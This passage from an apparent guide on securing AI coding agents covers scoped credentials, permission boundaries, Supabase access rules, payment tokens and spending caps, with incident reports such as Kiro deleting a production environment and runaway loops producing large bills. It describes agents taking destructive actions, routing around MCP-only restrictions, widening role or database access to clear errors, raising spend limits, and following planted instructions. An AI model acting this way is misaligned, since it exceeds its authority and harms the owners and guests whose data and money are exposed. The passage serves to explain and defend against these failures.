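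A credential's intended purpose limits its use only if the system receiving it checks for that purpose. Railway had this problem again in October 2026, when an attacker stole a credential meant only for finishing software builds. One of the company's internal systems accepted it as a trusted client, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026).

### The Kiro outage

Amazon had a similar accident but described the cause very differently. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that an AWS service had been down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. Kiro reportedly chose to delete the environment and recreate it. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China.

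Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the involvement of AI a coincidence. Afterwards it introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

Amazon is right about the access controls. If the engineer's role hadn't been able to delete that environment, Kiro couldn't have deleted it either. Employees quoted in the report said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions.

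Amazon's claim of "coincidence" is harder to accept, because access controls explain why the deletion was possible but not the decision to delete. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted a working environment to fix a smaller problem, but most would have hesitated. Companies have long given trusted staff somewhat more access than they need and relied on their judgement not to use it. Amazon's reply is best read as an admission that this practice is unsafe once an agent inherits the access.

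The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, Amazon has a commercial interest in Kiro, and the technical record isn't public. But the two accounts agree that the agent worked with an engineer's permissions and that those permissions were too broad, which is enough to draw the practical lesson.

### Two narrower policies

The obvious remedy is to give the agent less authority than the person it works for. Payment accounts and AWS accounts both now have tools for this.

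Stripe offers restricted API keys, for which the account owner sets each type of object to no access, read or write. As of October 2026, Vercel Connect, the hosting company Vercel's service for connecting software to outside accounts, can supply a restricted Stripe key for each agent. Suppose the guesthouse owner wants an agent to find out why some deposits fail. A suitable policy would be:

- **Payments:** read
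- **Everything else, including refunds and payouts:** no access

The agent can look up and report why a card was declined. If someone uses the "special requests" box to tell the agent to refund a stranger, Stripe will reject the refund even if the agent attempts it.

These permissions are still coarse. They apply to whole types of object, so an agent allowed to refund one guest can refund every guest. An agent with only read access to payments can still leak who paid for a room.

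AWS can apply different rules to a person and her agent even when both use the same login. As of 2026, AWS's own MCP servers attach a marker, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, to the requests that they pass on for an agent, and an access policy can test for it. An administrator who wants her agent only to look could write one rule:

- **When** `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true, **deny** every action except those on a list of read actions.

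In AWS, as in Cloudflare, a deny rule overrides any permission. If a rule denies deletions through AWS's MCP server, the administrator can still delete a test database through her browser, but her agent can't delete it through that server.

The rule covers only requests that pass through the MCP server. If the agent has a terminal, it can run AWS's ordinary command-line tool with the administrator's credentials. That request doesn't carry the marker, so AWS treats it as coming from her. The PocketOS incident suggests that an agent may try another route when it gets stuck. The rule is dependable only if the agent has no credentials that work outside the MCP server. Otherwise, the administrator should give the agent its own role with read-only permissions, which apply whichever tool it uses. AWS has announced IAM for Agents, which is a step in that direction.

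Some providers don't offer this choice. According to Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, the password for a customer's database at his company, Prisma, always lets its holder read and write the whole database. The customer can't limit the password to read-only access or to certain tables.

### Why setup work resists least privilege

A read-only agent can investigate failed deposits, but it can't set up a booking site, because setup consists almost entirely of creating and changing things. Setup also conflicts with least privilege in two ways.

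Nobody knows in advance which permissions the agent will need. The owner asks for a website, and the agent decides along the way that it needs a database, then storage for photos, then a scheduled job that sends reminders. Each of these needs its own permissions, and the provider often reveals them one at a time, by refusing a request and naming the missing permission. An owner who grants them individually has to come back to the screen every few minutes, and after several interruptions many people will make the agent an administrator instead.

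Removing permissions afterwards is harder than adding them. Once the site works, nobody is sure which permissions it still depends on, and removing the wrong one could stop bookings on a Saturday, so the administrator role stays in place.

An agent could predict the permissions it needs before it starts. Researchers have begun to study how well agents do this, and Salomon and colleagues cite AuthBench, which tests whether coding agents can work out a least-privilege policy. Asking the agent is a sensible way to get a first draft, but an agent that has misunderstood the task will list the wrong permissions, so somebody else has to approve the list.

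A simpler compromise is to give the agent broad authority only while the account is empty. This does little harm beyond the bill, because there is nothing to delete or steal. The owner could give the agent full permissions in a new account while it builds the site with invented guests. Before the first real booking, she would cancel the agent's credentials and issue narrower ones for maintenance. This works well for a first launch, but it doesn't help when she later wants the agent to add a service to an account full of guest records.

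The other conflict is that setup work often includes granting permissions to something else. On AWS, a running application gets its access through a role, a set of permissions that a program can take on. The agent has to create a role that lets the booking site read the guest database. If the agent is allowed to attach any permissions to the roles it creates, it can get around its own limits by creating an administrator role and using it, just as it could with a token that can create other tokens.

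An agent can grant overly broad permissions even when no attacker is involved. Suppose the new site fails with an "access denied" error. The quickest fix is to give the site's role administrator permissions, and an agent trying to get the site working could easily do that. The error would disappear and the tests would pass, but anyone who later found a security hole in the public website might be able to take over the entire AWS account.

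An agent can also use a role it didn't create. If it is allowed to start new programs and choose their roles, it can start one under a powerful role that somebody made years ago and have that program do what the agent itself can't.

### Permission boundaries

AWS's answer to the role problem is the permission boundary, which sets the most that a role can ever do. The boundary doesn't grant anything itself. In the ordinary case, a role can perform an action only if its own policy and its boundary both allow it:

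**what the role can do = what its policy allows ∩ what its boundary allows**

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between the two. Suppose the boundary for the booking site allows reading and writing its own database and storing room photos. If the agent gets rid of an error by giving the site's role administrator permissions, the role can still only use that database and store photos, so the careless policy doesn't make the site dangerous to the rest of the account.

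A boundary works only if the agent can't get around it, so the administrator has to add several rules:

- The agent may create a role, or change a role's permissions, only if the role has the approved boundary.
- It may not remove a boundary or edit the policy that defines it.
- It may start programs only under roles that have the boundary.
- It may not create users or access keys that have no boundary.

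The agent's own role needs a similar limit, and omitting any one of these limits can let the agent get around the restrictions. Some AWS resources also have their own access policies. If such a policy names a particular user directly, the permission it grants can apply even though the user's boundary doesn't include it.

The main drawback is that somebody has to set the outer limit before the agent starts, again without knowing what it will need. This is easier than listing exact permissions because the limit can be generous. An administrator can rule out billing, user accounts and every other project without knowing how the booking site will store its photos. But the agent may stop halfway through a job if it needs something the limit excludes, and a misled agent can use anything the limit allows, including deleting the guest database if the limit lets the site's role do so.

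Errors also become harder to trace. When AWS refuses a request, the cause may be the role's policy, the role's permissions boundary or a rule for the whole organization. An agent that can't tell which may keep adding permissions to a policy that isn't the cause, and these will take effect if somebody later loosens the boundary.

Writing a boundary is clearly worth the effort for a company with a cloud team, which can use the same one for a hundred projects. The guesthouse owner has no such team, and her site depends on four companies. A boundary in AWS doesn't limit what an agent can do at her email provider, and Railway's tokens and Prisma's passwords have no equivalent. She has to get the same protection through cruder separation: an account that contains only the booking site, a token that works only there, and a copy of the guest list that the agent can't reach.

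## Databases and access rules that the agent configures

A narrow token or a separate account limits what the agent can do, but not what it lets other people do. To build the booking site, the agent has to decide which data to make available to guests, strangers and other programs, and it writes those decisions into the database as access rules. These rules stay in force after the agent's own credentials expire.

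An agent with tightly restricted access can therefore still make a private database public. Suppose the guesthouse owner gives her agent a token for one project, with no control over billing or her other sites. The job requires permission to create tables and set their access rules, and an agent with that permission can open the guest list to anyone on the internet. The provider has no obvious reason to refuse, because some tables, such as the one with the room descriptions, should be public.

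### One booking table under four settings

On a traditional website, the visitor's browser sends requests to a server, and only the server connects to the database. On many sites that agents build, the browser instead sends its requests straight to a company like Supabase, which hosts databases that run on the open-source program PostgreSQL. Each request carries a key that any visitor can find in the page's code. The key is meant to be public, since it identifies only the project and not the visitor.

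The protection comes from row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature. The developer attaches rules to a table, and the database applies them to each row before it returns or changes that row. Suppose the guesthouse's table has three bookings:

| Booking | Guest | Room | Special requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ana | Blue | Late arrival |
| 2 | Ben | Garden | Wheelchair access |
| 3 | Chloe | Attic | It's a surprise, please don't ring my husband |

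If the table is reachable from the web, the setting determines who can read what:

| Row-level security | What a stranger can read with the public key | What Ana can read when signed in | What Ana's "My bookings" page shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | All three bookings | All three | Booking 1 |
| On, and a rule allows everyone | All three | All three | Booking 1 |
| On, and a rule allows any signed-in guest | None | All three | Booking 1 |
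| On, and a rule matches each guest to her own bookings | None | Booking 1 | Booking 1 |

The worst rule, `using (true)`, differs from the correct one, `using (auth.uid() = guest_id)`, by only one short expression. The correct rule compares the signed-in user's ID with the ID stored in the row.

The last column never changes because the page requests only Ana's bookings. Her browser's request includes a filter, which the database applies whether or not a rule exists. A stranger can send the same request without the filter, but the owner never sees that happen because she tests her site by clicking through it. Supabase's dashboard doesn't reveal the problem either, because the owner is the administrator there and sees all three bookings under every setting.

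An overly strict setting causes visible trouble. If the agent turns on row-level security but writes no rules, queries made with the public key return nothing, and even Ana's page is empty. The agent then loosens the rules until the owner stops complaining, and nobody complains if they end up too loose.

Even a careful agent can get access rules wrong, because reading, adding, changing and deleting each need their own rule. A guest who may add a booking, for example, shouldn't be able to mark it as paid. The rules also apply to whole rows. If the site has a calendar of free rooms, a rule that lets visitors read booking 3 to see that the Attic is taken also shows them Chloe's note. To prevent this, the agent has to store the dates separately, which takes much longer than opening the whole table.

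### The Lovable applications

The Swedish company Lovable makes a tool that builds websites from plain-language instructions, usually with a Supabase database. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) says that on 20 March 2025 he changed one request sent to Linkable, a site built with Lovable, and received data on all its users, including about 500 email addresses.

The next day he and a colleague, Kody Low, scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. Their script opened each home page, recorded the requests the page sent, and repeated them with the filters removed. It found inadequate rules at 303 addresses in 170 projects, about 10% of those scanned. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys.

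Both men worked for Replit, a competitor, but an engineer at Palantir independently found the same weakness in April and posted about it publicly, after extracting home addresses and the amounts people owed. The 10% figure is harder to interpret because showcase projects aren't a random sample, and the script checked only home pages, so it would have missed tables that a site uses only after login.

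Lovable added a security scanner on 24 April. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had a rule, so it would have passed `using (true)`. He went back to Linkable a month later and found that its rules now worked for signed-in users, but he could avoid them by removing the login header from his request. He then added a record that listed him as a paying customer, though he had not paid.

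INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the weakness in its database as *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The entry notes that Lovable disputes the CVE because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. But in a reply on X, quoted by Albergotti (2025) in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, Lovable acknowledged, "We're not yet where we want to be in terms of security".

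Making customers responsible, as Lovable's terms may well do, is a poor way to protect data. Lovable sells to people without technical training, who can't be expected to fix an access rule they have never heard of. Lovable could change what its product generates for all of them at once.

### Moltbook's four fixes

The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the public key to its database within minutes. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that exposing the key would have been harmless with row-level security, but Moltbook had none, so anyone with the key could read and change the entire database.

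The database held 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and 1.5 million API tokens, each of which gave full control of an agent's account on the site. Some agents had shared OpenAI keys in their conversations, so Moltbook's mistake also exposed its users' accounts at another company. Anyone could also rewrite any post to plant instructions that thousands of other agents would read.

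Moltbook responded quickly, making four fixes within three hours of Wiz's report at 22:06 UTC. The first, at 23:29, closed three tables, and the second, at 00:13, closed the private messages and several other tables. Wiz then found that it could still edit posts, and Moltbook stopped this at 00:44. At 00:50 Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses, and Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00.

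It took four rounds, with professional help, to find every table and operation that needed protection. Wiz understates the problem when it traces all this to "a single Supabase configuration setting". If Moltbook had stopped after the first fix, its owner would have had good reason to believe the problem was solved.

### Larger scans

Two companies ran much larger scans later in 2026. The American security company UpGuard looked for readable databases at about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase. It requested a table named "users" from each one, according to Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. The German firm Crissy Field took 159,041 Lovable projects from a public web archive, and 34,545 of them used Supabase, according to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*.

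| Scan | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | 1,645 showcase projects, home pages only | 170 with inadequate rules |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 domains | 16,326 readable databases, of which 9,104 held personal data |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects on Supabase | 24,664 returned records, and 7,403 sites showed email addresses |

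The 9,104 figure comes from Abbi Labs' page *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, which credits UpGuard for the number. Abbi Labs sells scans of this kind.

Crissy Field found that a stranger could read records in 71% of the projects. Those records weren't necessarily leaked, since some data is meant to be public, such as a restaurant's menu. The 21% of projects that showed email addresses is a better guide to how many leak private data, although some of those addresses were probably there for customers to use. The three scans used different samples and methods, so they don't show whether the problem is growing.

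Some of the leaks were serious. Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports that UpGuard found nearly 5,000 user records from a Canadian immigration service, with 884 passwords stored as plain text. Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (2026) describes a database from an African consulate in France in which 25,000 records showed which emergency housing each person lived in.

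It is less clear how many of these databases an agent set up. Clubic quotes UpGuard's researchers as saying that AI coding agents built the sites and that the owners didn't understand the configuration. According to Origo, the researchers cautioned that the scan doesn't show this for all 16,000. Origo's version is safer, because people made the same mistake before agents did, and a finished database doesn't show whether a person or an agent left out the access rule.

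There is still good reason to suspect agents. After the Lovable reports, Supabase turned on row-level security by default for tables that people create in its visual editor. According to Clubic and Infobae, the default didn't cover tables created through the API, which is how agents create them. People who can't read the access rules were most likely to create tables this way, without the default protection.

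Bil Harmer, Supabase's head of information security, told TechCrunch that projects are "secure by default" and that customers share responsibility for security, according to Infobae. Lovable pointed to both Supabase and its customers, calling Crissy Field's findings part of a wider setup problem among Supabase users. Many of these customers don't know that the companies consider them partly responsible.

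Abbi Labs says that Supabase stopped automatically opening new tables to web requests on 30 October 2026. The new default is safer because a forgotten setting now leaves the table private. But existing tables keep their access, so a booking site built in the spring is no safer than before. An agent building a new site will also open the bookings table as soon as a page needs it, and protecting the bookings will then depend on the access rule again.

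Bad access rules also occur outside Supabase. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, a June 2026 study of applications that people built by describing them to an AI, covers 1,186 vulnerabilities. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 flaws affecting 64% of the applications. Small applications had fewer flaws each, but about four times as many per line of code as the largest ones, so the guesthouse owner's application could have flaws even if it is simple.

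Sometimes the whole application is public, so row rules don't protect the data it displays. The security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from four companies, of which about 5,000 (just over 1%) contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Most of the rest may have been public on purpose, but an employee who publishes an internal tool without a login leaks whatever it displays.

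### Insecure server configuration

Agents also write instructions for setting up servers. The tool Ansible installs and configures software from such instructions, which it groups into "roles". Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, asked 16 AI models to write a role that installs the web server Tomcat and its Host Manager. The one-sentence request didn't mention security, and the models couldn't search the web.

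All 16 answers contained "security smells", patterns that often indicate a weakness. None of the models used Ansible's vault for passwords, so sensitive values were left in the code. Fifteen omitted error handling and six failed to set file permissions. Six produced code with syntax errors, though such errors tend to stop a bad configuration from reaching a server.

On a security scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged about 0.60, only slightly below the 0.63 average for the whole collection, which included 119 roles by human authors. Each model produced only one Tomcat role at this stage, so the study can't establish how often a given model makes a given mistake.

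The researchers then asked each model whether its code followed a recognised standard. Code from the seven models that named a suitable standard scored slightly lower on security (0.599) than code from the six that claimed none (0.618). The difference is too small to mean much, but it doesn't support the common habit of asking an agent whether its work is secure and accepting a yes.

Next the researchers put the requirements into the prompt. They used 21 controls for Tomcat and 7 for the database MongoDB, taken from benchmarks by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes recommended settings. The Tomcat prompt was about 1,700 words long, and a typical line specified who should own the log folder and who could read it.

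Only four models produced working code that followed the prompt well enough to test:

| Model | Tomcat controls met | MongoDB controls met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 85.7% |
| Best human-written role | 23.8% | 42.9% |

Konala and colleagues describe all four models as generating compliant code, which overstates the performance of one that met only 38% of the controls. The comparison with human authors is also unfair, because the models were given the checklist and the human authors hadn't been asked to follow it. A fairer reading is that a capable model can apply precise requirements very well, but most of these models couldn't handle a long list of them.

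All 16 date from about mid-2025 or earlier, and current models probably follow long lists better. A more lasting problem is that the original request doesn't mention security. The guesthouse owner can't ask for 21 controls she has never heard of, so whoever makes her agent has to put them in its standing instructions.

### Access that AWS sets automatically

A provider can also handle the access rules for the user. In the new AWS projects, console workflows and coding agents automatically set up access between supported services. Micah Walter's number service used a small program, a database table and a public address, and Help Net Security notes that he never wrote a permission rule to connect them. AWS hasn't listed the supported services or the security controls it adds to each project.

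The case for this is strong because AWS can test a default, watch it in thousands of accounts and correct it for everybody. A novice writes a rule once, under pressure to get the site working, and learns of a mistake when a stranger finds it. Help from an agent may make novices more careless. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it.

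But AWS can only automate decisions that don't depend on the particular business. The program behind a booking page needs its own table, and a default can connect the two. The business has to decide whether Ben may see Ana's booking or whether the cleaner may see phone numbers. The Lovable and Moltbook failures involved this second kind of decision, so automatic access between services would not have prevented either.

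When an agent writes the access rules, there is also nobody who knows why a permission exists. Suppose a new administrator finds that the program that sends reminders can also delete bookings, perhaps to clear cancellations. She could ask a colleague who had written the rule, but if an agent wrote it, she will probably leave it in place.

Konala and colleagues observe that human-written configurations rarely record the reasons for security settings, and the person who knew them has often left. Agents could do better, because writing a sentence of explanation takes them almost no effort. They have to write it when they grant the access, since an explanation produced a year later will be a plausible guess.

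Tested defaults are clearly better for the guesthouse owner, who wouldn't have known why a grant existed anyway. A company that keeps other people's data should also accept the defaults, but require the agent to record which feature needs each grant. An administrator can then remove a grant in a test copy and see whether that feature breaks.

### Checks before and after launch

An agent can check its own configuration before the site goes live. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build complete web applications, gives them 11 Supabase tools. One of these, `get_advisors`, returns warnings about problems such as missing row-level rules. Such a warning could have alerted Moltbook's founder if his agent had requested it and acted on it.

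A missing rule is much easier to detect than a wrong one. Software can see that a table has no rule, but it can't tell from the database alone that guests shouldn't read each other's bookings. Somebody has to say so and then test it, which takes a few minutes with two invented guests:

1. Sign in as Ana and request every booking. Only hers should come back.
2. Remove the login and, with only the public key, request them again and try to add a booking marked as paid. Nothing should come back, and the new booking should be refused.
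3. Sign in as Ana again, then try to change Ben's booking and to mark her own as paid. Both attempts should fail.

The second step would have caught both faults that Palmer found when he returned to Linkable, since each appeared only after he removed the login. The agent can write and run the whole test, but the owner should first tell it in plain words who may see and change what. Otherwise, if the agent misunderstood this when it wrote the rule, it will probably repeat the mistake in the test. The test also has to run again whenever the agent adds a table.

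Once the site is live, an outside scanner can examine it as a stranger would. Supabase's partner listing *Aikido* describes a product that searches a site's code for the public key and looks for tables with missing or badly written rules. Abbi Labs offers a free check that takes about 30 seconds and also looks for Supabase's secret `service_role` key. That key bypasses row-level security, so even correct rules don't protect the data if an agent has pasted the key into a page.

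These scanners test the real site, so they are a useful check on the agent's report. But a scanner that only sends read requests, like Abbi Labs', won't detect that strangers can edit posts, and one that never signs in won't detect that Ana can read Ben's booking. Scanners may also flag as exposed room prices that are meant to be public, and an owner who gets several such false alarms may ignore the real warning about her guests' data.

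If an outside scan finds an open guest list on a live site, the owner can restrict access to the table in a minute, but she may never learn who has already copied the list. She should therefore run the scan and the two-guest test while the table contains only the entries for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

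## Spending limits and access to payment accounts

An agent that sets up a guesthouse's booking site also spends the owner's money. It can charge her card for something with a set price, such as a domain or a monthly plan. It can run up usage costs, because many providers bill for computing time or messages after the customer has used them. If the agent leaves a program running, the bill grows without anyone approving a purchase. The agent may also be able to act on the account where the guesthouse receives or holds its money, for example by refunding a deposit or paying an invoice.

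These powers need different safeguards. A payment token protects the card, but usage costs need a limit that the provider enforces. Neither measure protects the balance in the guesthouse's payment account.

### How a shared payment token works

Stripe's version of the payment token is the shared payment token. In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the "agent" that issues one is an application with its own Stripe account. In Stripe Projects, Stripe creates the token and the coding agent only triggers the process:

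1. The owner enters her card once, on a Stripe checkout page.
2. She or her coding agent chooses a paid plan, say at the database company.
3. Stripe creates a token for that company and includes it in the request for the plan.
4. The database company charges the token through Stripe. It can see the card's brand and last four digits, but never the full number.

Each provider gets its own payment token and bills against it, according to *Stripe* (Mestci, 2026), a report by the hosting company Render on a talk by Banna. A token names the seller that may use it and sets a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lets one seller charge up to $10 within 24 hours. A thief who steals a token from one provider can't spend it with another seller.

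A token stops working when the seller uses it up, it expires or the issuer revokes it. Revoking it prevents new payments but doesn't cancel the plan, so the owner still has to cancel it with the provider. Revoking a token may also be difficult, because the commands in Stripe's *projects billing* let the owner show or replace the card and change the limits, but none of them revokes a single provider's token.

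For an ordinary purchase, Stripe has the issuer set the spending limit to the purchase price. Stripe Projects instead uses a limit that renews every month, which suits subscriptions but gives each provider ongoing access to the card.

The token keeps the card number from both the coding agent and the provider, so neither can leak it, but it doesn't prevent unwanted purchases. If the agent chooses the wrong domain, or a planted note causes it to upgrade the email plan, Stripe still issues a valid token and the provider still charges it. Stripe can give sellers risk scores along with a token, including one for the likelihood that a bot is using it, but bot use is expected when the customer has asked an agent to make the purchase.

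### Four limits and one budget

In April 2026, Cloudflare said that Stripe set a default limit of $100 a month on an agent's spending with each provider. The limit applies to each provider separately, although Cloudflare described it as giving the agent "a budget". The booking site uses four providers, so at the default they can charge up to $400 a month in total, or $4,800 a year.

According to Stripe's November documentation, a global limit is the default cap for each provider, and a customer who wants to cap the total has to set individual limits that add up to it. Four $25 limits would cap the booking site's spending at $100 a month, as long as the agent uses only those four providers.

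| Limits the owner sets | Most that four providers can charge per month | Most after the agent adds a fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global limit of $100 | $400 | $500 |
| Global limit of $50 | $200 | $250 |
| Global limit of $25 | $100 | $125 |
| Global limit of $100, with $25 for each of the four | $100 | $200 |

The figure in the last row still doubles when the agent adds a provider, even though the row follows Stripe's advice. Individual limits cover only the providers the owner has thought of, and the global limit applies to any new one. She should therefore set a low global limit and higher individual limits for the providers that need more.

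The default may also have changed since April. In May, Kernel, a company in the catalogue that rents out web browsers for agents, gave the default as "often $50" on its page about Stripe Projects. Stripe's November documentation gives no default amount. The owner can avoid relying on the default by setting her own limit before the agent starts.

A limit can also be too low for legitimate purchases. Kernel warns that its $200 plan costs more than the default limit, so the charge will fail unless the customer raises it. The guesthouse's payment for a domain could fail for the same reason if the yearly fee exceeds the monthly limit.

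An agent that meets this error may try to raise the limit with `stripe projects billing update`. Stripe's reference for the command mentions no separate approval. Stripe's support page recommends the command to users whose limit is blocking a service, and an agent looking for a fix could easily find that advice.

Stripe is stricter with companies that build its provisioning service into their own products. *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide for a private preview in November 2026, tells them to get fresh approval from the user before increasing a limit, and never to let a coding agent call the service directly. The same precautions would make sense for the command-line tool. Until Stripe adds them, the limit protects well against accidental overspending but poorly against an agent that tries to get around it.

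### When spending reaches the limit

Stripe's spending limit controls what a provider may charge. It can stop the agent from adding or upgrading a paid service, because the provider requires payment first. With usage-based billing, the provider delivers the service first and charges later, so the limit may block the charge only after the agent has run up the cost.

In its guide for platforms, Stripe calls the spending limit "an authorization limit, not a lifecycle policy". It warns platforms not to assume that reaching the limit deletes a resource or keeps the service available. The provider decides whether to block further usage or bill for it later.

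As of May 2026, Neon, a database company in Stripe's catalogue, only sent alerts when spending passed a set threshold. Projects kept running and adding charges, according to Neon's *Spending notifications*. Neon said automatic suspension was coming soon. In the meantime, customers could set quotas for computing, storage and data transfer through its API.

Suppose the owner sets a $25 limit in Stripe on what her database provider can charge, and her usage comes to $60. The charge would fail, but she would presumably still owe the money. Lago, which makes billing software, treats an exhausted shared payment token like any other failed payment and sends the customer the usual reminders until somebody attaches a new token.

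For usage, she needs a limit at the provider as well. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes one for its API that rejects further requests once a project or organization reaches its monthly amount, though a little extra usage can go through before the block takes effect. Cloudflare suggests that customers who raise the Stripe limit set Budget Alerts on their Cloudflare accounts, but an alert helps only if someone sees it in time to act.

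### How AWS pauses a project

AWS lets the owner set a monthly limit on what a project's usage can cost. If the project reaches the limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources. The owner pays only for what the project uses, so in Help Net Security's example, a project with a $50 limit that uses $32 of services costs $32 plus tax.

The minimum spending limit is $20 or AWS's conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. The estimate reflects what is running now and what the project cost last month. If the agent has already started several expensive machines, the owner has to stop them before she can set a $20 limit.

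AWS sends notifications at 50%, 75% and 90% of the spending limit, and when it expects the project to reach the limit within ten days. Pausing the project preserves its data at first. To restart it, the owner has to raise the limit and may have to restart some resources by hand. If she does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data. A guesthouse that closes for the winter could lose its guest list if nobody reads the emails.

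She can also choose earlier controls. About seven days before AWS expects the project to reach its limit, it can stop new resources from launching. It can pause idle resources about five days before, and the most expensive ones about four days before. Pausing an expensive resource can mean deleting it. AWS terminates an expensive virtual machine after saving copies of its disks. If the main cost is reserved capacity for a custom AI model, AWS deletes the capacity and the model's weights, and the customer has to train the model again.

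These early controls depend on costs rising slowly enough to forecast, but an agent can spend much faster. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to scan a hobbyist network in May. It started five large AWS machines for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done, and the bill reached $6,531.30 in 24 hours. That is about $272 an hour, enough to use up a $20 limit in under five minutes.

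Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that practitioners warn cloud billing lags roughly a day behind an agent's spending. AWS promises that its limit keeps the bill from growing past the set amount, but doesn't say how soon after the usage it pauses a project. AWS may absorb any overrun, at least for a while. When an owner reactivates a paused project, AWS includes "any usage that was not charged" in the minimum for her new limit, which suggests that she might have to pay for that usage to get her site back.

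The limit is available only on AWS's Paid Plan. A new account starts on free credits, and the owner has to upgrade when the credits run out or the account is more than six months old. AWS says that customers cannot reverse the upgrade, which applies to all their projects at once. After upgrading, the owner pays for any usage beyond her credits.

AWS's instructions make setting a spending limit optional when a customer moves to a paid plan, although Help Net Security describes it as part of the move. After the upgrade, the customer can choose "Set spend limits" or "Continue". A customer who chooses "Continue" has an account with a card attached and no spending limit, so she should set one before her agent's next session. A project's owner can remove the limit at any time, and AWS then stops monitoring the project's costs.

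### When a cap takes the site offline

A cap that stops usage can take a business's site offline when demand is highest. Suppose a popular travel site recommends the guesthouse, and thousands of people look at its rooms over a weekend. The guesthouse's site reaches its limit on Saturday, and AWS pauses it. If a room costs $120 a night, one lost booking would cost more than raising a $50 limit to $100.

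AWS designed its spend limits for experiments, learning and sandboxes, and says they suit production only where a brief pause is acceptable. An agent that runs a test in a loop can use up the limit and take the site offline. A stranger can do the same by sending junk traffic, though without a limit the owner would get a large bill for that traffic instead.

Vercel's spending cap can take unrelated sites offline. When a team reaches its spending amount, Vercel pauses the live version of every project the team has, and visitors see an error page. An agent's experiment with a recipe website could therefore close a guesthouse's booking site if the same team owns both. According to Vercel's *Spend Management*, this automatic pausing is on by default. Raising the amount doesn't bring the sites back, so somebody has to resume each one separately.

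Vercel also lets customers choose a milder response, such as switching to a static version of the site. A plain page with a phone number would let a guesthouse keep some of its bookings.

Separate limits for development and production reduce the conflict. In AWS, the owner could put the agent's experiments in a separate project with a $20 limit and give the live site a much higher one. A runaway test would then pause only the test project. Stripe's limits don't allow this separation, because all spending at one provider counts towards the same limit. If the agent spends the database company's whole allowance on test databases, the next charge for the live one may fail. These limits are also monthly, so an hour of heavy spending can use up the allowance for the rest of the month.

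### Who paid for unexpected bills

According to Cross, AWS reduced the bill for the DN42 scan to $1,894, about 71% less than the original, and the person who ran the scan asked the community for donations to cover the cost. Cross writes for a small trade site, and the details are hard to verify.

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), Semafor's technology editor, describes leaving OpenAI's Codex running on a computer at home while he travelled in Europe. The agent got into a loop, reviewing the same data repeatedly, and OpenAI kept charging him $5 for more credit, on some days more than 20 times. He had never set a limit on these automatic top-ups. The charges came to just under $500, and OpenAI's support chatbot gave him no refund.

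BestHub's *Burned $1400 in an Hour* reports that a loop cost a Cursor user $1,400 in an hour, and that Cursor's chief executive confirmed a full refund after the user complained publicly. Cursor had a monthly spending limit but no daily or per-task limit, so nothing would stop an expensive loop early in the month.

Code an agent writes can keep running up charges after the agent has finished. In the forum post *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, a user says that in June 2026 a program written by Google's building agent kept calling a paid API after errors. Google's support team said it couldn't handle the billing dispute and sent the user to the forum to ask for a refund. A safeguard that monitors only the agent's session would miss this kind of cost.

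Large companies have had bigger accidents. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon overspent by $1.8 million on a coding project that used Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent at a financial company that made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour because it kept trying to fix a corrupted record. Churchill's account is second-hand, from a report by Google Cloud and its security company Mandiant.

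Some of the largest bills come from stolen keys. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had taken its access keys from a server and used them to run Claude models. The agency had built its chatbot for a cheap model, but the keys worked for every model on AWS's Bedrock service. Narrower permissions or a spending limit would have helped.

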